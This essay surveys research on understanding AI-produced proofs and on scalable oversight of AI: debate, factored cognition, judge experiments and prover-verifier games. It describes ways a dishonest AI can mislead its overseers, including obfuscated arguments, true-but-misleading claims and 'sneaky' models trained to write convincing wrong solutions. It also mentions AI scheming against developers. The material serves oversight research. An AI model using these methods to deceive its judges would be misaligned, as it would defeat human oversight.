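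These findings are compatible with a distinction between following steps and grasping the whole, because a strong student is likely to be good at both, just as a fit person is likely to be good at both running and swimming. Help with one need not improve the other, and in Fuller's experiment the scores for summaries and for justifications did not rise together.

Nobody in these experiments only checked the steps, and even people asked only to check a proof may do much of the work of understanding it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, recorded the eye movements of experts and novices and found that they read in almost the same way whether they were asked to judge a proof or to understand it. If checking does involve that work, people who check a short proof usually gain some understanding of it, but a proof assistant can check a proof without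 anyone having to read it that way.

### Learning with Lean and with chatbots

A proof assistant can also help people read proofs. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which AI models translate a short written proof into Lean and link the two versions. The reader chooses a number and sees each step worked out for it. If the number violates one of the theorem's assumptions, the tool marks the steps that fail. Readers can also click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on.

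One theorem in their experiment is that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. For example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25. In the proof, p is the product of the outer terms, n(n + 3) = n² + 3n. The product of the inner terms is n² + 3n + 2, or p + 2. The whole expression is therefore p(p + 2) + 1, which equals (p + 1)².

Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with this tool, and another pair with the written proofs and the chatbot Gemini. They had 15 minutes for each pair and then answered questions from memory. On questions about dependencies, examples, assumptions and shared methods, their answers averaged 2.6 out of 3 for correctness after using the tool and 1.7 after using the written proofs and chatbot.

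One question was how the theorem about squares could be generalised. A student who had used the tool answered that you can change the spacing of the numbers if you also adjust the constant you add. A student who had used the chatbot thought that you always add 1. With a spacing of 2, 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 is 105. Adding 1 gives 106, which is not a square, but adding 16 gives 121, which is 11². Both students had the median score for their condition.

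An instructor who did not know which tool the students had used also preferred the descriptions written after using the Lean version, in 77.5 per cent of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90 per cent for the other. These preferences are weaker evidence of understanding. One of the descriptions that lost explained the plan quite well in words, but the instructor preferred one that spelled out the algebra. Two graders agreed much better about how detailed the descriptions were than about how much understanding they showed. The Lean version gave no advantage when students had to put the shuffled steps of a proof back in order.

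Students using the tool tried about 11 examples each, while those using the chatbot asked fewer than three questions on average. The tool's users may therefore have learned more simply because they could try examples quickly. Kambhamettu and colleagues reply that the link to Lean made this possible. Every student had either the tool or the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than reading the proof alone.

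"Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning" (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment that did include students without AI. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey received different kinds of help with mathematics exercises. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the exercises than those who had only their notes and textbooks, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without the chatbot. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The students were solving problems, not reading proofs, but the result fits Roy's suggestion that readers do less of the work when help is always available.

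These experiments give little support to the idea that more explanation of the steps helps readers grasp the whole. The e-Proofs supplied a great deal of explanation but improved nothing that Roy and colleagues measured. The self-explanation training and the Lean tool worked better, perhaps because they gave readers something to do with each step. An overseer may therefore learn more by predicting what happens when an assumption fails, and then asking the AI system, than by asking it to explain each line.

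### Experts and longer proofs

It is hard to say how far these results extend to a mathematician reading a long AI proof. A reader can keep eight lines in mind, so these experiments did not test whether people can navigate a proof too long to remember. The researchers also knew what a good answer looked like, because mathematicians already understood the proofs. And students may read differently from experts.

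In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged whether short arguments were valid. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features, such as algebra, and the mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often. An article on the Oxford University Press blog adds that the mathematicians did this particularly when the argument left a justification unstated. Experts seem to do spontaneously what the self-explanation training teaches.

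Mathematicians often do not read every line of a published proof. In 2011 Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos reported interviews with nine mathematicians and identified three strategies for reading published proofs: relying on the authority of others who have read the proof, going through it line by line, and dividing it into parts. The mathematicians said they understood proofs in terms of their main ideas and methods. In a later survey by the same researchers, 92 per cent of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it line by line.

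Critics objected that the proofs in the 2012 eye-tracking study were too short to show how experts read. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (2018) therefore recorded mathematicians reading entire research papers, and found no evidence of skimming. People may read more dutifully in front of an eye-tracker, but mathematicians' accounts of how they come to understand a proof may also be unreliable.

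Experts also disagree about whether proofs are valid, and Inglis and Alcock noticed this even with short arguments. In 2013 they and two colleagues reported asking 109 research mathematicians about an argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who accepted it usually did not change their minds when they heard an objection that others had raised.

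Roy and colleagues report that experts do tend to notice false claims and arguments that prove the wrong thing, but differ over which gaps are acceptable. Lean settles that question for a formal proof by allowing no gaps, but experts may still disagree about whether a prose explanation of the proof is complete.

### Thinking that you understand

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and locks. People then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device works and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because many found they could not explain the device. The fall was much smaller for other kinds of knowledge, such as film plots or how to carry out a familiar procedure.

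Rozenblit and Keil thought people overestimate how well they understand a device partly because they can see many of its parts while they look at it, and mistake what they could work out on the spot for what they already know. A proof on the page could have a similar effect, especially if an AI system is available to explain it, but these experiments didn't test people reading proofs.

Fuller's experiment provides some direct evidence about proofs. Of the students who read the calculus proof in levels after an introduction to the format, 75 per cent gave their understanding the highest possible rating, but only 51 per cent answered the transfer question correctly. So at least 24 per cent claimed to understand the proof fully but failed to apply its method. Among students who read it in the usual order, at least 11 per cent did the same. Full understanding should include being able to use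 the method, though one wrong answer doesn't show that a student understood nothing.

Students also liked e-Proofs, giving them an average rating of about 25.5 out of 32 in a survey of 38 students. Roy and colleagues think the students were right that e-Proofs made the proof easy to follow at the time, but that this ease was a poor guide to what they would remember. Bastani's students seem to have made a similar mistake, because those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others.

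Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett applied the idea to scientists in "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (2024). They argued that scientists who rely on AI could produce more while understanding less, and might not notice. Scientists might think they understand a subject more deeply than they do, or that they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those AI can test. They might also treat an AI system as if it had no point of view. Messeri and Crockett were describing risks, and did not run an experiment to measure how common these illusions are. The first illusion is the most relevant to AI proofs. A mathematician with a verified theorem and a fluent explanation has good reason to be confident that the theorem is true, and could easily mistake that confidence for understanding why it is true.

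Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain the devices, before anyone had told them what they had got wrong. Readers can therefore test themselves even on a proof that no expert yet understands, by writing down how the argument works without consulting the text or the AI system. But this reveals only the gaps they notice. A reader who writes a coherent but mistaken explanation would probably become more confident.

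## Overseeing AI by splitting its arguments into checkable parts

Testing your own understanding takes time, and AI systems can produce arguments much faster than people can study them. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than the people overseeing them. Several proposals, most from before 2025, involve splitting an AI system's argument into parts and having people judge only the parts.

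### Small tasks for people and models

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition as a person breaking a hard task into subtasks, each of which they can finish in a manageable time. If different people take the subtasks, nobody has to see the whole task. To check a company's report, for instance, one person might confirm a quotation, another might redo a calculation, and a third might see only their two answers and decide whether these support the report's conclusion.

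Iterated amplification gives the subtasks to AI models instead. As the researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), you first train a model to imitate you doing small tasks. You then do a bigger task by giving parts of it to that model, and train a second model to imitate the two of you working together. After many rounds, a single model does the work of an enormous tree of people, each with a small task. As with the thousand people who each check a few lines of a proof, nobody has followed the reasoning as a whole.

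Another method rewards a model for each reasoning step, not only for its final answer. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in AI solutions to competition mathematics problems. A model trained on such labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on whether the final answers were right. The labellers could read everything before a step, so they had more context than the workers in factored cognition. But they could only judge whether a step looked right, so a model rewarded this way might learn to write steps that look right whether or not they are.

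### A debate followed to its last step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two AI systems, each trained to win. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

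One of their examples is a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a range. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, if her two numbers add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too. Bob picks a half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her numbers for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
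|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 56–59 |
| 56–59 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 56–57 |
| 56–57 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 57 |

The judge now only has to decide whether 57 is prime. It equals 3 × 19, so Bob wins. Anyone could count the primes below 64 without help, but a debate about the primes below a billion would take only about 30 rounds, and the judge would only have to do about 30 additions and test one number.

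Debates about ordinary questions could work in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined case in which one AI system, the coder, writes a large change to a program and another, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The coder traces through the function, the critic disputes a step that uses an outside library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can check which version the company runs without reading the program.

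Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised debate judged by a reasonably fast computer program. If one system supplies an answer x, the program can settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes this test?" If an opponent can then raise an objection y, the program can settle "is there an x that passes this test for every y?" Each further turn adds another "is there" or "for every" to the question. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, because they don't expect real AI systems to play perfectly.

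The theorem guarantees that the right side wins, but the judge need not learn why. Suppose Alice had truthfully answered 18. Bob would still have had to dispute something, and the debate might have ended with the judge confirming that 59 is prime. The judge would then have a good reason to accept 18, provided that Bob would have found a false half if there had been one. But the judge would have first-hand justification only for a few sums and the fact that 59 is prime, and would be trusting the contest for the rest. The judge would resemble the checker of a zero-knowledge proof, who is also convinced without learning why, though nobody designed debate to hide anything.

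*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduces the judge's part even further. It shows that if a debate can settle a problem at all, a judge can settle it by reading only a small part of the transcript. The number of places the judge must consult grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number. This saves the judge time, but someone who reads so little of an argument has little chance of understanding it.

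In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman hoped that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, it would ultimately rest on something where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". In the debate about primes, the human fully understands why the answer about 57 is correct, but not why the total is.

### Why judging the parts might be enough

The argument behind these proposals goes roughly like this:

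1. A person can judge each part of an argument without seeing the rest.
2. People usually judge the parts correctly.
3. If all the parts are sound, so is the whole.
4. If the whole is unsound, somebody can find a faulty part and show it to the judge.
5. Therefore people can reach a correct verdict on an argument that they could not judge as a whole.

Formal proofs satisfy the first three premises almost perfectly, and they don't need the fourth because the proof assistant's kernel checks every step. Debate relies heavily on the fourth because the judge sees only one path through the argument.

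Outside mathematics, people often can't judge one part of an argument on its own. Ought (2018), a research organisation that studied factored cognition, ran relays in which people worked on a problem one after another, each with a strict time limit, such as ten minutes. One participant recalled that they sometimes found a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and a few times spent all ten minutes reading. The turns that went well had a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for primes, which the participant could do without understanding the whole problem.

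People can judge each part of an argument correctly and still be misled by the whole. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe dishonest debaters whose claims were all true but together implied something false. Suppose a shop's sales rose after it launched a new website, and no competitor raised its prices. Someone who checks either claim will approve it. But if the launch was in December, the claims are poor evidence that the website helped. Barnes and Christiano propose also asking whether the claims, taken together, support the answer. This works if the person considering that question knows the month, which people might have left out because it didn't matter to either claim.

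Some parts of an argument are also as much a matter of judgement as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another is scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers. Experts are likely to disagree about this. The paper still recommends splitting such questions up, as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. That seems right, though the easier parts can still be hard to judge.

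Ought (2020) tested how reliably people judge the parts of an argument by having each person evaluate a single step. People did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they judged only the main claim, but they beat chance when the claims came with arguments one or two levels deep. However, participants disagreed so much about which steps were valid that the method was unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps.

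Mistakes can also make people reject good arguments. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a reviewer who checks an AI system's claim piece by piece and rejects it as soon as one check fails. Each added check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements, and the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in one out of every 100 requirements that are met. The organiser will reject about 40 per cent of good schedules unless they recheck each apparent conflict.

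### When the steps are only probable

An argument is certainly correct if every step is. But small doubts add up when steps are only probable, as in the fourteen-step policy argument. If an argument has twenty independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 36 per cent. The conclusion may still be true if a step fails, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it.

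An overseer would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each step to be 95 per cent sure of all twenty. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debates about physics. At the end of a long honest argument, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

Many good arguments outside mathematics avoid the problem because they don't form a chain. Suppose twenty studies find that a drug works, each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the conclusion needs only eleven of them. If the studies are independent, the chance that too many are wrong is less than one in 80 million. But they may not be independent, since they might all use the same faulty measurement. Someone who saw only one study could not notice that the others shared its fault. *Automated alignment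 is harder than you think* gives this kind of uncertainty as a reason people find it hard to combine separate results into an overall judgement of safety.

### Errors that nobody can find

Bob could find the false half of Alice's range because he could count primes. But Barnes and Christiano found in experiments that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

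Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers that could be the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but not which one, so whichever he disputes is probably true.

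Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, because Bob might persuade the judge that the quick test is much easier to verify. They were more worried about the physics debates, where honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater starts with the answer they have to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, then repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough reasonable-sounding false ones to support the answer.

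The judge then sees a long argument that one debater calls sound and the other says must contain an error somewhere. An honest debater with a long argument can end up in the same position. Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because nearly all the steps in the dishonest argument are correct too.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an honest debater's argument, written out fully in terms the judge can follow, can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about human experts, who can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident of an answer without being able to prove it to a layperson in small steps. The experts' confidence may rest on concepts they learned to trust through experience.

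Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the problem by having Bob give each of Alice's claims a probability of being true, instead of having him find the error. Alice chooses a claim and bets that his probability is too high or too low, and she gains or loses points depending on whether the claim is true. Bob can be certain that the 600-digit number is not prime and still give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice can't locate the factor either and bets that 90 per cent is too low for one of the claims, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities about this good without using too much more computation than Alice.

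An honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If each has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability of this is at most 4 × 5 = 20 per cent, even if the studies tend to fail together. For a chain of twenty steps, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 20 × 5 = 100 per cent, which provides no assurance. Bob can therefore defeat some correct arguments by being slightly doubtful about many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish such arguments from false ones, and they prefer to reject both.

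Their result improves on the claim that a flaw can always be found, since it works even when nobody can find one. But it limits only Alice's average winnings, so it suits training, which involves many debates, better than a single important decision. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and three of the researchers found and fixed the mistake.

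### Experiments with judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of debate experiments from before 2025. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study found that when debaters had no such advantage, judges who heard a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered by themselves.

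Two newer experiments are more encouraging about human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent correct after a debate. With a single AI adviser, which might argue for either side, they went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar topics in science and technology in several experiments. About half began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single adviser produced no improvement. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several judges, giving more weight to confident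 ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These gains are useful, but individual judges still made many errors after the debate.

One of these experiments comes close to testing understanding. Some people read a debate about one claim and then answered a different question on the same topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, the question could be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They got 58.4 per cent right, about the same share as people who were asked about the debated claim, but this was not clearly better than guessing. Also, someone who had learned only that the aircraft existed could answer such a question without understanding the debate.

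Debates did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be chance. This matters because most of these proposals would use AI models in place of human judges, whose time is expensive.

The gap in ability between the judge and the AI system also affects oversight. In an experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), AI judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a comparison of four oversight games found that debate held up best, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. The judges in all these experiments faced systems weaker than today's best.

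*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a successor to factored cognition. An AI system split each question into an average of about nine subtasks and sent people the 20 per cent it was least sure about. On a set of questions about long texts, it sent them only 0.5 per cent, so any benefit came almost entirely from the splitting. People could choose to look at the other subtasks, but if they didn't, they would miss any mistake the system was confident about.

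Studies of people overseeing AI agents suggest that checking steps can raise confidence more than accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they caught defects much more often on some tasks than on others. To know which test was missing, they would have needed to understand better what the whole program was supposed to do.

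### Solutions written to be checked

Developers can also train an AI system to write arguments that are easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A much larger model, the prover, is rewarded for writing solutions that convince the verifier, correct ones in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the process repeats.

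The sneaky solutions became quite subtle. One calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It sets up the division correctly but gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the cost is based on four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that mistake.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer were hard to check, and OpenAI says that people made nearly twice as many errors on them. After several rounds of the game, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training, and much more often correct. But they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call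 a legibility tax. People also seemed to get worse at spotting sneaky solutions as training went on. This result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected it.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. The first finds the answer in whatever way works best, and the second, the translator, rewrites its solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The Riemann proof went through a similar process, in which the first version only had to be correct and others rewrote it.

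Without such training, the reasoning of more capable models is not necessarily easier to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and gave weaker models the beginning of each, to see whether they could finish the problem. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for how much its reasoning helped the weaker models. But the overall link between accuracy and unhelpfulness was weak, and the third most accurate model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first. The paper's conclusion that the best models rank lowest is therefore too strong. The readers were also small AI models, not people. Still, the results show that a model can reach correct answers while leaving out steps that a weaker reader needs.

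In all this work, a solution is "legible" if a reader can tell whether it is right. A person can spot the wrong division in the paint problem without thinking about paint. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explaining how a model reasoned, and write that "correctness is more important than understanding" in high-stakes settings.

### When a correct verdict is enough

For many purposes, a correct verdict is enough. Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training, where people or models have to reward a huge number of answers. This requires only a correct verdict on each answer, and nobody could study them all anyway. A verdict can also be enough for a single decision, if someone has already settled what the question is and what counts as a good answer. For example, a company that only wants to know whether a change to its program is safe to install can reject it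 once the judge has confirmed that the change relies on the wrong version of a library.

Requiring overseers to understand all the advice they accept could even make decisions worse. They would have to reject a lot of good advice just because it was too complicated, and they might overestimate how well they understood the rest, as many readers do. Someone who knows they have settled only one narrow question may be less likely to make that mistake.

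It is harder to see how a verdict could help someone choose the right question, or notice that a specification leaves out something important. Defenders of debate have a good answer to the problem of omissions. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems debate where a person should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, and the first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge didn't need to have thought about passports. Two systems could similarly debate whether a specification matches what people want, and a system trying to win would have a reason to mention anything they had left out.

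This is probably the best use of debate for an overseer who doesn't understand an argument. But the judge still has to recognise that the omission matters, which is easy with a passport and much harder with a definition that thousands of lines of code depend on. Irving and colleagues also point out that after training, a system can give its answer without a debate, so its users would hear no objections unless they asked for them.

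Applying a debate's result to a new situation is even harder. Suppose the company upgrades its library a month after the judge rejected the change to its program. The judge can say that the old objection no longer holds, but not whether the change would now work, because the debate followed only one line of criticism. Someone who understood the program would have some idea of what else to check. The judge can ask for another debate, which may take little effort and be quite reliable, but only if someone realises that the upgrade matters.

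## Whether some sound arguments are beyond human understanding

An overseer who accepts the verdict of a debate may hope to understand the argument later, with more time and a good teacher, but that might never happen for some arguments. People who call an argument "beyond us" can mean quite different things.

People who say an argument is beyond human understanding may mean that nobody will understand it with the time, money and interest that people actually have. They may mean that nobody could understand it in their head, though someone with paper, software or colleagues could, as is already true of much ordinary mathematics. Or they may mean that no human could understand it, even with unlimited time, equipment and teaching.

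The last claim is by far the hardest to support. When people fail to understand an argument, the reason could always be practical, and a single success would refute the claim.

### Cognitive closure and universal explainers

In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a grasp of that theory. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn thought that humans are closed in the same way to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, although the property isn't supernatural. Noam Chomsky had earlier distinguished problems, which human minds can solve, from mysteries, which they can't. He pointed out that rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction. Human minds are products of biology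 too, and Chomsky argued that the structure that makes them good at some tasks must make them bad at others.

Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals is misleading, because a monkey doesn't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people can ask about consciousness. This objection isn't decisive, since someone can understand a question and still be unable to understand the answer. A similar objection works better for formal proofs. Every term in a Lean proof is defined, through other definitions, from a few basic notions that people already have, so people can state the proof's concepts. For such a proof to be beyond human understanding, people would have to be able to unfold every definition and still never see the point of any of them.

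The physicist David Deutsch argues the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), claiming that people can understand anything that has an explanation. He starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. He considers understanding a kind of computation and the brain a general-purpose computer. He concludes that another being could surpass us only in speed and memory, and that people can add both with tools.

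Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding something. Suppose an AI system understands a proof that no person does. Someone with enough paper and patience could run the system's program by hand, like Searle in the Chinese room, and get the right answers without understanding them. Deutsch could reply that this person should learn the explanation instead of running the program, but the argument was supposed to settle whether a person could learn it. He could also suggest that people might one day add memory directly to their brains until the explanation fits. Perhaps they could, but McGinn's claim is about the minds people have now, and Deutsch would then be talking about minds they might acquire.

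### Easy to understand, impossible to write out

First-order arithmetic is about numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. In 1936 Gödel announced that each step up makes some proofs enormously shorter. Ketland's *Some more curious inferences* (2005) states the result as follows: for any computable function g, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof in the lower system is longer than g(l), where l is the length of the shortest proof in the higher one. If g(l) is 10ˡ, such a theorem whose shortest proof in the higher system has 100 lines would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ lines in the lower one.

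George Boolos gave a concrete example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). Read as a claim about positive whole numbers, it has five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = 2.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. If x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion, that f(5, 5) has property D, is easy to see. The number 1 has the property, and if a number has it, so does the next. Every positive whole number therefore has it, including f(5, 5).

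But f grows extremely fast. The first three premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x and f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, while f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos. Boolos estimated that any first-order derivation of the conclusion has at least f(4, 4) symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ketland explains that the derivation roughly has to turn f(5, 5) into 1 followed by "plus one" again and again. In second-order logic, the proof fits on a page, because one can define the set of all numbers reachable from 1 by adding one and prove that f never leads out of it.

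Ketland has since formalised Boolos's example in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (2022). Automatic provers also found the short proof in *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022). They discovered the necessary lemmas by themselves, but only after people had supplied suitable shorthand notation.

Boolos concluded that first-order logic is a poor model of how people recognise that one thing follows from another. One of Ketland's more everyday examples is that if 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Anyone can see this, but a first-order derivation that doesn't refer to numbers or sets would probably take more than 100 million symbols.

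So an argument can be impossible to write out in one system and still be easy to understand. But Gödel's theorem guarantees a shortcut like Boolos's for only some long proofs, and a 100-line proof that uses sets of sets of numbers could still baffle its readers.

Logicians have also shown that some proofs have to be long. In any fixed system like Lean's, no computable function of a theorem's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a computer could find out whether any statement is provable by searching every proof up to that length, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this. Some short theorems therefore have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime. An overseer need not worry about the longest of these proofs, because no AI system could write them down. The difficult cases are proofs short enough for a computer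 to store but too long for a person to hold in mind.

### Truths with no short reason

Gregory Chaitin found a more extreme case, a set of truths that no system can prove from much shorter axioms. Suppose you write a computer program by tossing a coin for each bit until the program is complete. Chaitin used the name Omega for the probability that this program eventually stops. He proved that a system whose axioms and rules can be described in n bits can establish at most n + c binary digits of Omega, where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. To prove a thousand more digits, mathematicians would have to add about a thousand bits of new axioms, which amounts to assuming the digits.

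Chaitin describes these digits as true for no reason simpler than themselves. There is no argument for them to follow, so they are not examples of sound arguments that humans can't follow, and an AI system could do no better. Chaitin's result is also consistent with Deutsch's view, which covers only what has an explanation. But the result does show that not every mathematical truth has an illuminating proof.

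### Twelve levels of summary

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that it is closer to four. What counts as one thing depends on what the person knows. The digits 149162536 are nine items to most people, but one to somebody who notices the squares of 1 to 6. Psychologists call this chunking. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people chess positions for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back correctly from memory and a beginner about four, but the master's advantage nearly disappeared when the pieces were placed at random.

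A reader might be able to understand a very long proof by chunking it. If the reader can hold four parts in mind, one summary could cover four lines, a higher one could cover four summaries, and so on. Twelve levels would cover 4¹² lines, or about 16.8 million, which is nearly all of the original Riemann proof. Even the 76,000-line version would need about eight levels.

The twelve-level tree contains about 5.6 million summaries. Reading them all at a minute each would take about 47 years of full-time work, but a reader could get from the theorem to any particular line by reading only twelve.

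For this to count as understanding, every summary must state the result of each part below it in terms that the reader can use without opening that part. It must also make clear why the four results together are enough for the claim above, and why anyone would choose those four. Hamami and Morris ask for much the same at each branch of a proof's plan. If a summary fails to do this, the reader has only a list of the parts below it and has to trust everything in them.

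A good summary usually depends on an idea. Someone can confirm that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by doing 99 additions. "The first fifty additions come to 1,326" is a true summary of about half the work, but it doesn't help. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) gives the familiar alternative of writing the numbers forwards in one row and backwards in another, then adding the rows. Each of the hundred columns adds up to 101, so the two rows total 10,100, and half of that is 5,050.

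Such an idea may not exist at every level. If a proof consists of 5,000 cases that have nothing in common, the reader has no pattern to group them by, like a chess master looking at pieces placed at random.

### Wins that nobody can explain

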